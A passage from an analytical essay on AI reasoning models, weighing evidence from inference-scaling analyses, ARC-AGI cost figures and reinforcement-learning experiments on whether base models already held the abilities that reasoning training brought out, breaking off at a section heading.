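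Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) reached a different conclusion from the same data. Even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers were about twice as long as its predecessor's, so some of the gain Ho and Berg had credited to training came from writing more. Ho and Berg had mentioned this as a caveat, and Ord corrected for it. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at several output lengths and extended the trend to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The difference between that estimate and the older model's actual score is the gain from training at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

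| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The trend on Mock AIME can't stay linear at low scores, because scores can't fall below zero. Ord also tried curved trends, and longer answers still contributed much more than training did. A more serious limit is that all three rows compare the same two models from one company. Ord notes that if Anthropic made other improvements between the two, his figures overstate the contribution of reinforcement learning, which would strengthen his conclusion.

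Ord's calculation is right for estimating how much of the gain raises the cost of each answer, but it doesn't show that the extra tokens would have produced that gain without the training. On AIME 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about 11 points from a vote over 64 attempts. On Mock AIME, a similar test, the whole improvement was 49 points, with about thirty times as many tokens. If 11 of those points could have come from using more compute on the old model, the other 38, or 78 per cent, needed the training. Counting the effect of extra compute before that of training, rather than after it, therefore attributes most of the gain to training. Ord would probably not object, since he says that training taught the model to use such long chains productively.

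How much slack there was therefore depends on how much text the model could generate. At the length of an ordinary chatbot answer, reasoning training added 4 to 9 points, which few people would call an overhang. For a user willing to pay for thirty times as much text, models without the training fell far short of what was possible.

### Tasks on which reasoning helped little

Ho and Berg compared the average scores of reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts on every benchmark for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs. The reasoning models scored essentially no higher on about 10 per cent of the benchmarks, but more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the rest. Gains varied even for a single model. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a compute-equivalent gain four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

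Reasoning barely helped on GeoBench, which tests how well models can work out where a photograph was taken, or on Lech Mazur's creative fiction test. OpenAI reportedly found little difference between o1-preview and GPT-4o in personal writing and editing. The usual explanation is that reasoning training needs answers a program can check, and no existing program can check whether a story is good.

That explanation fits fiction better than geography. The location of a photograph is as easy to check as the answer to a sum, so GeoBench must be hard for some other reason, perhaps because a model either recognises the road signs and vegetation or does not. Ho and Berg suggest that weak image understanding and a lack of effort by the labs both played a part. But they also found that reasoning models did better on a different visual test, VPCT, and that o1 beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which asks for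 creative, open-ended answers, even though OpenAI probably used more compute to train GPT-4.5.

The 10 per cent figure almost certainly understates the share of ordinary work that saw no benefit. Benchmark designers prefer questions with definite answers because the answers are easy to mark, and reasoning training works best on such questions. A count of office tasks might look quite different, but nobody had made one when Ho and Berg wrote.

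### The price of o3's ARC-AGI score

The most expensive gain of the period came in December 2024, on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview version of o3 scored 75.7 per cent with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024. Using the price that OpenAI later set for a related model, o3-pro, ARC Prize estimated that these runs cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle respectively, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle it had paid people.

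Judging by the published totals, each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so all the extra spending went on more attempts. A 170-fold increase in compute added 11.8 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase, compared with 30 on o1's inference chart. The last part of the score therefore came from using more inference compute, and the return was poor.

The first 75.7 per cent is harder to dismiss as a product of extra compute. ARC Prize said that o3 was not just brute force and that no amount of extra compute would have given GPT-4 this result. However, OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. The o3 released to customers four months later was a different model with less compute. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025),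 it scored 41 per cent on its low setting and 53 per cent on medium. On high, it often failed to return an answer, and on easy puzzles it used more tokens than on medium to reach the same solution.

By 2026 a score like the preview's cost less than a dollar. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, collected results up to February, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives the closest match:

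| System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 (%) | Cost per puzzle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts (Dec 2024) | 87.5 | $4,560 | ARC Prize |
| o3-preview, 6 attempts (Dec 2024) | 75.7 | $26 | ARC Prize |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (Dec 2025) | 90.5 | $11.64 | Vahdati and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash (by Feb 2026) | 84.7 | $0.17 | Vahdati and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (by Feb 2026) | 93.0 | $1.88 | Vahdati and colleagues |
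| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort (2026) | 88.0 | $0.67 | ARC Prize |

The price fell from $4,560 to 67 cents, a factor of about 6,800, but this overstates the later models' improvement because the starting price came from a very wasteful setting. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the 390-fold saving between o3-preview and GPT-5.2 Pro to running fewer attempts in parallel. The cheaper o3-preview setting, which used six attempts, is a fairer starting point. Gemini 3 Flash scored 9 points higher than o3-preview did in that setting, for about a 150th of the price. Even one of those six attempts cost more than $4.

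Training on similar puzzles may explain part of the fall, since developers have been able to do this since ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019. The harder ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in March 2025, reduces this problem somewhat, though developers have also tried to raise their scores on it. In April 2025, o3 on its medium setting scored 2.9 per cent at $2.52 a puzzle. Claude Opus 4.8 on its high setting later scored 72 per cent at $2.74. Spending per puzzle was almost the same, so higher inference spending cannot explain the difference. By July 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored above 90 per cent on both versions at a negligible cost.

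### Falling prices and shorter chains

Costs have also fallen on tasks other than puzzles. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in the cost of an answer would be offset in about a year and a half to two years. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, but that is still equivalent to a fivefold fall over a full year.

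Several changes reduced the cost of inference. Developers trained small models on the long chains written by large ones, a technique called distillation. They also trained models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Chips and the software that runs models on them improved too. Distillation matters most for the argument about slack. In a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post from January 2025, Gwern Branwen argued that OpenAI's main use for a model like o1 was to generate training data for its successor. When o1 solved a problem after a long search, the lab could remove the dead ends and train the next model on the solution. On this account, a lab runs the long search once, and later models reach the answer with much less compute.

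Prices are an imperfect guide to costs. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the decline partly to economic forces such as competition, and Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) warned that AI companies had been attracting customers with low prices that would rise as they prepared to go public. But a subsidy cannot explain why GPT-5.2 needed so many fewer tokens than o4-mini. Epoch AI also cautions that distilled models tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than in real use, and that there is probably a size below which a model can't be capable at all.

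Ord's argument holds up better at the frontier, where the newest abilities are still expensive. Michael Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, compares this to the pricing of cars by model year. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked whether agents complete longer tasks only because people spend more on them. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* answers that a model which uses ten times as many tokens on a job ten times as long is no less economical, since a person would also charge ten times as much. The increase matters only if the model's cost grows as a share of what a person would charge. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 did not depend on such growth, but its charts illustrate the idea with invented data.

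Redwood's distinction does little to defend the first reasoning models against this view. An AIME problem takes a student as long as before, so when a model writes thirty times as much to solve it, the cost relative to a person rises thirtyfold. But more reasoning does not always raise the total cost. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, the model scored 35.2 per cent for $49,791 with its reasoning effort set to none and 62.7 per cent for $26,098 at the maximum, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

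Falling prices are therefore strong evidence against the claim that reasoning models would stay a luxury, but weaker evidence that the labs had overlooked something cheap. In late 2024, users had to pay for most of the gain each time they asked a question. The low prices of 2026 depended on newer chips, better base models and training data generated by expensive reasoning models, none of which labs had in 2022.

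## Did the base models already have the ability?

The view that the gains lay unused for years is strongest if reasoning training only brings out abilities a base model already has. Pretraining was the expensive part, so a lab with such a model had already paid for most of the ability and only needed a way to bring it out. If the training creates the ability, the gain did not exist until somebody did the training, and labs had much less to overlook.

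Researchers usually test this by giving a base model and a copy trained with reinforcement learning many attempts at the same problems. If the copy solves only problems that the base model also solves now and then, training has made existing answers more common, but if it solves some that the base model never does, training seems to have added a new ability. Experiments have produced both results, depending heavily on how hard the problems are and how long the training lasts.

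### Hundreds of attempts at each problem

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison and won a runner-up award for best paper at the NeurIPS conference. Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that had received reasoning training. The base models were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, plus one from Meta with 8 billion. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts.

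In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved at least once in 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the model's score on a single attempt, but the share of problems it could solve at all fell by five points. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After training, the model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

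Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, and narrows the range of problems it can solve. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. They also compared six training algorithms on the same problems, and after 256 attempts three of the trained models matched the base model or did very slightly better. Coverage fell clearly only in the longer run shown above.

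Some of the base model's successes could be lucky guesses, because 1,024 random guesses, the largest number of attempts in these tests, would include the answer to a given AIME problem about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems on which fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts succeeded, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. On AIME, after removing problems that the model could guess without reasoning, they found sound solutions to five of the six hard problems they could judge. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a program that passes all its tests is rarely a lucky guess.

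The hand checks were fairly generous, though. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct is about the possessions of a town's 900 residents. The model gets a negative number of residents, rejects this as impossible and starts again, which is behaviour people associate with reasoning models. It eventually reaches the right answer, 73, from a sound formula, but it gets two sums wrong, writing 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905, and the errors cancel.

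Yue and colleagues' own training run was also modest, with about 460,000 attempts of at most 8,192 tokens each. R1-Zero's used 5.3 million attempts and allowed far longer ones. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would take a model beyond what its base model can do.

### Sampling the same model differently

A long list of attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which one is right. Karan and Du (2025) looked for a way to get better single answers from a base model without training or a checker. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, they reasoned that if training only makes likely solutions more likely, a program should be able to do the same directly.

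A base model assigns a probability p to every text. Karan and Du sample texts in proportion to p^α, with α set to 4, so a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The familiar method of lowering the "temperature" sharpens each choice of token separately, which gives different results. Suppose a model begins with step A 45 per cent of the time and always continues it in the same way. It begins with step B 55 per cent of the time but then splits evenly between two continuations. Sharpening one step at a time favours B because it is the more likely first step, but sharpening whole texts favours A because the single text that begins with A has a probability of 0.45, while the two that begin with B have 0.275 each. Karan and Du's method therefore favours steps with one likely continuation over steps with several less likely ones.

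Nobody can list all possible texts, so the program approximates. It picks a random point in its draft, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and keeps one of the two versions, favouring the more probable one. It repeats this many times as the draft grows. This uses about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer.

The sampler raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, from 49.6 to 74.8 per cent on 500 MATH problems, compared with 78.5 per cent after GRPO training. On a programming test, the sampler did slightly better than training on mathematics (57.3 against 53.7 per cent). But lowering the temperature alone raised the MATH score to 69.0 per cent, two-thirds of the gain from training. The trained model's answers averaged only 671 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model. The GRPO training was a weak version of reasoning training,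 without the long chains of thought that distinguished o1 and R1.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried the same sampler on harder problems. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, and a copy they had trained with GRPO. On MATH problems the sampler recovered 18 per cent of the gain from training, partly because their baseline already used a lower temperature. On AIME problems it brought no consistent gain. The sampler had trouble with long texts, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12 to 22 per cent, so the result does not prove that the base model lacked the solutions. But the sampler failed to bring them out on the kind of problem for which reasoning models became known.

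### Changing one token in twenty-five

Zhang and colleagues then asked which parts of the trained model's behaviour mattered. They ran both models side by side on 120 AIME problems. Wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, the program used the trained model's choice, and everywhere else the base model went on writing. The trained model supplied only about 4 per cent of the tokens, yet the combination achieved 90.5 per cent of the gain. They also tried several cheaper interventions:

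| Change to the base model | Solved in one attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5 |
| Force the first word to be "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Force "Alright", then use the base model's own top choice wherever the models differ | 14.7 |
| Use the trained model's choice wherever the models differ | 18.4 |
| *Trained model alone, for comparison* | *19.3* |

Much of this favours the storage view. The base model generated 96 per cent of the successful text, so it could already carry out most of the steps. A single opening word recovered about a third of the gain, so that part did not require new mathematical knowledge.

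The remaining gain was harder to get. The trained model supplied about 250 tokens in an average answer. Most of these were ordinary changes of wording, but each changed what the base model wrote next, and answers became nearly twice as long. Using the base model's own most probable token at the same points helped much less, and a rule that inserted "Wait" cut the score by more than half. Training had evidently taught the model how to continue at particular points, and Zhang and colleagues found no simple rule that reproduced those choices.

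With 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61 per cent of the problems, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination solved 67.5 per cent. Its lead over the base model could be chance, but its lead over the trained model was clear. The trained model's results with many attempts may therefore understate what it learned, because training also made its attempts more alike. Over 16 attempts at a problem, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers and the trained model 8.0. On a test with short numerical answers, the base model's greater variety also gives it more chances to be right by luck.

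The success of "Alright" complicates all experiments on recent base models. Zhang and colleagues cite related work that describes the word as a cue from Qwen3's training data. A model pretrained on a lot of step-by-step reasoning may need only a cue to produce more of it. If earlier reasoning models generated some of that text, as OpenAI's models generated some of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base, then part of the base model's ability comes from the earlier models' reasoning training.

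### A thousand examples, or one

Another way to test for stored ability is to see how little training brings it out. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions, had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models write solutions, and selected 1,000 difficult and varied questions. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, to imitate the solutions to those questions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 7 chip-hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero.

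The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, or from 8 problems to 15. Muennighoff and colleagues then added a technique they call budget forcing. When the model was about to end its reasoning, the program replaced the marker that ends the chain of thought with "Wait". The model often went on to find a mistake, and its score rose to 56.7 per cent, or 17 problems. Repeating this more than about six times did not raise the score further, and too many repetitions could send the model into loops. Adding "Wait" made Zhang and colleagues' base model perform worse, so it seems to help only a model that has learned how to continue after it.

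In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 examples, and it scored 57.1 per cent on AIME and 94.8 per cent on MATH. They proposed that a model needs only a few good demonstrations of reasoning if pretraining has already given it the relevant knowledge. As support, they noted that Llama 2 was pretrained on 1.8 trillion tokens in all, while Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. *LIMO* compares its AIME score with 6.5 per cent for earlier fine-tuned models, but it did not start from those models, so the difference overstates the effect of the 817 examples.

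*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the thousand-example result as evidence that reasoning ability is latent in pretrained weights. That is true of mathematical knowledge, since a thousand solutions couldn't contain it all. It is less clear for checking and backtracking, because these habits came from the teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues' student model, s1, nearly matched the 60.0 per cent scored by the Gemini model that wrote its examples. A later version of s1 used solutions from R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Only 53.6 per cent of the original thousand solutions were correct, which suggests that the student learned a way of working more than particular facts.

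Yue and colleagues show how much a teacher can add. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's chains of thought. It solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested, unlike the models that had learned only from their own attempts. The 7 chip-hours therefore leave out most of the cost. In 2023 nobody could have bought a thousand solutions from a reasoning model, but a lab could have paid people to write out their full reasoning, including dead ends.

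Reinforcement learning on a single problem does not involve a teacher. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training this way can match the results of training on thousands of examples, and concludes that the ability was "already buried in the base model". The model learns only from its own attempts at one problem, so it is hard to see where else a general improvement in mathematics could come from. Other researchers have had gains on MATH even from rewards that were partly or wholly wrong, and a reward that carries no information about which answers are right cannot teach a model to find them.

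Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. Base models often give answers in a format that the grading program doesn't accept, and a little training corrects this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that formatting accounted for most of the improvement in short training runs. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy under lenient grading rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, a modest gain in reasoning itself. In a separate test with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, training corrected the answers to 29 school-level problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but the base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

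Leaked test questions could also produce results like these. A base model that saw a problem and its answer during pretraining may give the answer occasionally, and a little training may make it do so regularly, which would look exactly like stored ability. Muennighoff and colleagues searched their training examples for overlaps with the test questions, and Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates of AIME 2022 and 2023 problems from theirs, but neither step changes the data on which Alibaba pretrained the models. The MATH problems had been public for years by then. Low scores with ordinary sampling do not rule out leaks, so the cleanest experiments use problems written after the model was pretrained.

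### Problems the starting model never solved

Several experiments with newly made puzzles have found gains that look like new ability. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 synthetic test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, so its average chance of success on one attempt was very probably below 0.03 per cent. After reinforcement learning in stages on 742 similar puzzles, it solved all 100. The paper also cites ProRL, a project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. ProRL expanded the range of problems a model could solve, mainly on tasks that the base model did badly, such as puzzles about letters drawn on a grid.

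Setlur and Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University have tried to explain why some experiments find new ability and others don't. They agree that training often just sharpens the base model, and they expect this when the training limits answers to less than about 8,000 tokens, uses a narrow set of problems and rewards only the final answer. Under those conditions, the easiest way to earn more reward is to repeat whatever already works. Yue and colleagues' own training run fits that description almost exactly. Setlur and Kumar also note that training with false or self-generated rewards has improved scores on MATH but has not done well on harder contests such as AIME.

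One view is that a model discovers new solutions when training leads it to chain together skills it already has. This matters most when the model is better at checking answers than at finding them. If each guess independently fails with probability 0.9 and the model always recognises a correct one, then a chain of thought with 20 guesses succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. The base model might never write a chain with 20 rounds of guessing and checking, even though it can do each round.

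In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a small Llama model. In a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target, the model was better at checking an equation than at finding one. Training made its answers longer, and it kept improving when they allowed it 8 to 16 times as many tokens as in training. The model could not reliably check long multiplications, and after the same training, longer answers helped little on that task. They helped more after the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples that included checks. This evidence suggests that new solutions depended on a skill the model already had.

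Their main result is not decisive, because a gain over 32 attempts can disappear with more attempts. Training improved Qwen3-1.7B's score over 32 attempts as well as over one, and they take this as evidence of more than sharpening. But Zhang and colleagues' trained model led its base model by more than 8 points at 64 attempts, and that lead had vanished by 256.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) make the most careful case for new ability in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small model from scratch on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them, so they knew everything it had seen. The task was to reduce a string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took too many tokens. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning that rewarded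 only the final letter, it solved such problems within 16 attempts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step against the rules, so they could also see how the model did it. The model first became more reliable at single steps. Later it began to merge several steps into one valid shortcut, such as replacing *bae* directly with *a* instead of going through *bc*, and it reused these shortcuts on new problems. Training only on the model's successful attempts, as STaR did in 2022, brought faster gains at first but then stalled. The model learned to copy everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps, while GRPO also used failed attempts and so discouraged invalid steps. That may be one reason STaR's gains looked so modest.

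The experiment also worked with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. The model first learned the individual steps from examples. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the token limit but very few of the longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. It also applied a shortcut that neither the examples nor the training problems had required. The harder circuits were hard because they were too long for the token limit. Before GRPO, the model might have solved many of them with a higher limit, so what it lacked was the shortcut.

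Pretraining still mattered a great deal. When Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained models on data in which the reducing steps seldom followed one another, reinforcement learning never reliably produced shortcuts, even when those steps were just as common overall.

### Where sharpening becomes a new ability

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half of the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so in a test with 1,024 attempts it will almost certainly fail every time and appear unable to solve it. If training raises its reliability to 95 per cent per step, it will solve the problem 36 per cent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues more generally that training improves the small steps that the model can already do sometimes, and that the trained model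 combines these steps into solutions that the base model did not produce.

Training cannot start with the 20-step problem, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such problems need some outside structure before learning can begin. Shorter problems that use the same steps can provide that structure. This explains why training on ordinary competition problems tends to stay within the base model's range, while planned sequences of puzzles go beyond it.

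No finite number of failed attempts can show whether a model lacks an ability or just succeeds very rarely. The argument about slack depends more on whether anyone could have used the ability, by what method and at what cost.

A correct answer that a model finds once in a thousand attempts is of little use to most users. At 5,000 tokens an attempt, producing one takes about 5 million tokens, and neither voting nor an imperfect checker is likely to pick it out. Training that makes the right answer appear nine times in ten gives users something new in practice, even if the base model could already produce that answer.

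Reasoning training also needs a checker, but only while the developer trains the model on problems with known answers. Afterwards the model can apply what it learned to questions whose answers nobody knows. This is the main reason to count higher reliability as a real gain.

Some of the stored ability was less rare. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the base model solved 16.7 per cent of the AIME problems by voting over 16 attempts, close to the 19.3 per cent that the trained model solved in one attempt. Voting used about eight times as many tokens but needed no training or checker. Lower temperatures and voting were standard techniques by 2023, so anyone willing to use the extra compute could have exploited this part of the slack. Voting also raised the trained model's score, to 25.8 per cent.

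Base models from 2024 onward seem to have had most of the knowledge and individual steps that reasoning models use. On problems at the level of MATH, a little training or clever sampling was enough to get the models to use them. On harder problems, these methods either failed or relied on an already trained reasoning model, and developers had to do much more training to turn occasional successes into reliable ones. The experiments all used models from 2024 or later, so they can't show how much of this ability a 2022 model had.

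## Would the method have worked on earlier models?

To test the charge of neglect, someone would have to take a leading model from 2022 or early 2023, give it the kind of reasoning training that worked in 2025, and measure the improvement. Apparently nobody has reported doing this. A large improvement would mean that the labs had left a real gain unused, while a small one would mean that the models were not yet good enough for the published ideas to work well. In *Here’s something that confuses me about o1/o3*, a forum post asking why nobody had trained a reasoning model in 2022, the writer guessed that the obvious approach fails without some unknown trick.

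### How weak is too weak?

Reasoning training needs a model that already solves some of the problems, because GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of zero when all of them fail. By the pass@k formula, a model that is right 20 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in eight attempts at a problem. A model that is right 0.1 per cent of the time has less than a 1 per cent chance. On average, the stronger model needs about ten attempts to produce a group of eight that includes a success, and the weaker one needs about 1,000. Developers therefore choose problems to suit the model. According to Lambert, many test each problem in advance and keep those that the model solves roughly 20 to 80 per cent of the time.

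A weak model's rare successes may also teach it the wrong thing. Random guessing gets 0.1 per cent of AIME answers right, and a program that checks only the final answer would reward those guesses.

But the threshold depends on the problems as well as the model. In 2022 PaLM solved 56.5 per cent of GSM8K with a single chain of thought, so nearly every group of eight attempts would have contained both successes and failures. Minerva solved a third of MATH that year. GPT-4o solved only 9.3 per cent of AIME problems in 2024, so a 2022 model would have solved almost none. The labs could still have started with school mathematics, so the calculation alone doesn't excuse them. It is less clear whether training on easy problems would have enabled those models to solve hard ones.

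### Lowering the threshold

The method could in principle have worked on earlier models, because long problems combine the steps that a model practises on short ones. A model that solves two-step problems 20 per cent of the time will solve a ten-step problem made up of five such problems about once in 3,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate on two-step problems to 80 per cent, it will solve the ten-step problem about once in three attempts, and can then learn from long problems too.

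A lab can also buy more attempts. A model that is right 0.1 per cent of the time needs about 1,800 attempts for the same 83 per cent chance of at least one success. At 500 tokens per attempt and GPT-4's 2023 price of $60 per million tokens, one pass through 8,000 problems would cost about $430,000. OpenAI's cost would have been lower, but a training run needs many passes.

Before R1, models were usually fine-tuned on worked examples before reinforcement learning, but the wrong kind of examples can do harm. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral on about 15,000 short, tidy solutions. It started reinforcement learning with higher accuracy than a model that had skipped the examples, but ended with lower accuracy. It also checked its work and tried alternatives less often, and more fine-tuning made the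 final result worse.

Zeng and colleagues also found that when they penalised Llama-3.1-8B for putting its answer in the wrong format, its responses grew longer and longer but no more accurate, and training collapsed. A lab that followed normal practice in 2022 could have made either mistake and attributed the failure to the model.

### DeepSeek's small models

DeepSeek found something like a threshold in model size. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* describes early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, whose answers grew longer but became repetitive. Neither model improved meaningfully on AIME. DeepSeek saw substantial gains when it moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and concluded that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the base model.

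Size can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek later succeeded with a different 7-billion-parameter model. It chose Qwen2-Math-7B because Alibaba had released it in August 2024, before o1 came out, so it could not have learned from o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and 18.1 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 per cent for Alibaba's ordinary chat version. Leaked answers can't explain the 2025 score, because that contest took place after the model's release.

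*DeepSeek-R1* does not explain why one small model failed and the other succeeded. Qwen2-Math is a specialised mathematics model, and DeepSeek may also have improved its training in the meantime. Small models can evidently learn the skill, since a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 per cent on AIME 2024, three times GPT-4o's score, after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's solutions. The hard part for a small model seems to be finding long, useful chains of thought without examples from a stronger model.

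Qwen2-Math-7B is the best evidence that reasoning training did not need text from earlier reasoning models, but it makes the date at which the method would have worked only a month earlier.

### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

In early 2025, most successful attempts to reproduce R1-Zero on small models used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, while Meta's Llama models often improved little. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared a 3-billion-parameter model from each family on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent.

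Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting a subgoal, and working backwards from the target. Before any training, the Qwen model showed all four more often than both the small Llama model and Llama-3.1-70B, which is over 20 times Qwen's size. Backtracking was uncommon even in the 70B model, which Meta released in mid-2024, so greater size alone might not have given a 2022 model the habit.

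Next they fine-tuned the small Llama model on Countdown solutions that displayed these habits, and it then improved as much as Qwen did. Solutions that reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Filling the chain of thought with placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30 to 35 per cent, so it needed the habits and not just more tokens.

One experiment by Gandhi and colleagues bears directly on what a lab could have done in 2023. OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages from that year, contains few examples of checking or backtracking. They picked out pages that did, rewrote them as questions with worked reasoning, and continued Llama's pretraining on the result. Training on just 8.3 million tokens let Llama match Qwen after reinforcement learning. The same amount of mathematical text without checking or backtracking helped little.

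This mostly favours the view that the gains lay unused. The web pages existed in 2023, but a Qwen model from late 2024 selected and rewrote them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Countdown solutions. A large lab could easily have paid people to do this work instead. At 1,000 words an hour, writing 8.3 million tokens would take about 6,000 hours, or three people working for a year. But the lab would first have had to know which habits to ask for, which researchers in 2025 could see in working reasoning models.

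### Better text before reinforcement learning

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried a much larger intervention called mid-training, which means continuing pretraining on a smaller, better-chosen dataset before fine-tuning. They began with Llama-3.2-3B, which had responded badly to reinforcement learning on MATH problems. It typically answered immediately and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

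They trained it on 200 billion tokens, mostly high-quality mathematical web text, and then on another 20 billion that included worked solutions. The version that received long chains of thought improved from 7.4 to 25.8 per cent on 500 MATH problems before any reinforcement learning, and matched Qwen2.5-3B after it.

Training on one collection of mathematical web pages led to large gains after reinforcement learning, while training on another such collection led to marginal gains and the familiar repetition. Ordinary benchmarks were also a poor guide to how much a model would gain. Models with 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training had similar scores before reinforcement learning, but the one with 100 billion did better afterward. A lab in 2022 could not have relied on test scores to decide whether a base model was ready for reinforcement learning.

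The long chains of thought in this experiment came from R1, which no lab had in 2022. But a version without R1's solutions was only marginally worse after reinforcement learning, especially on hard tests, so most of the improvement didn't depend on them. The experiment still depended on a later model, because Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to help select and clean their web text.

A base model from 2022 would also have been trained on far fewer step-by-step chatbot answers from the web than DeepSeek's V3-Base was, because ChatGPT did not come out until November of that year.

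### Gains from random rewards

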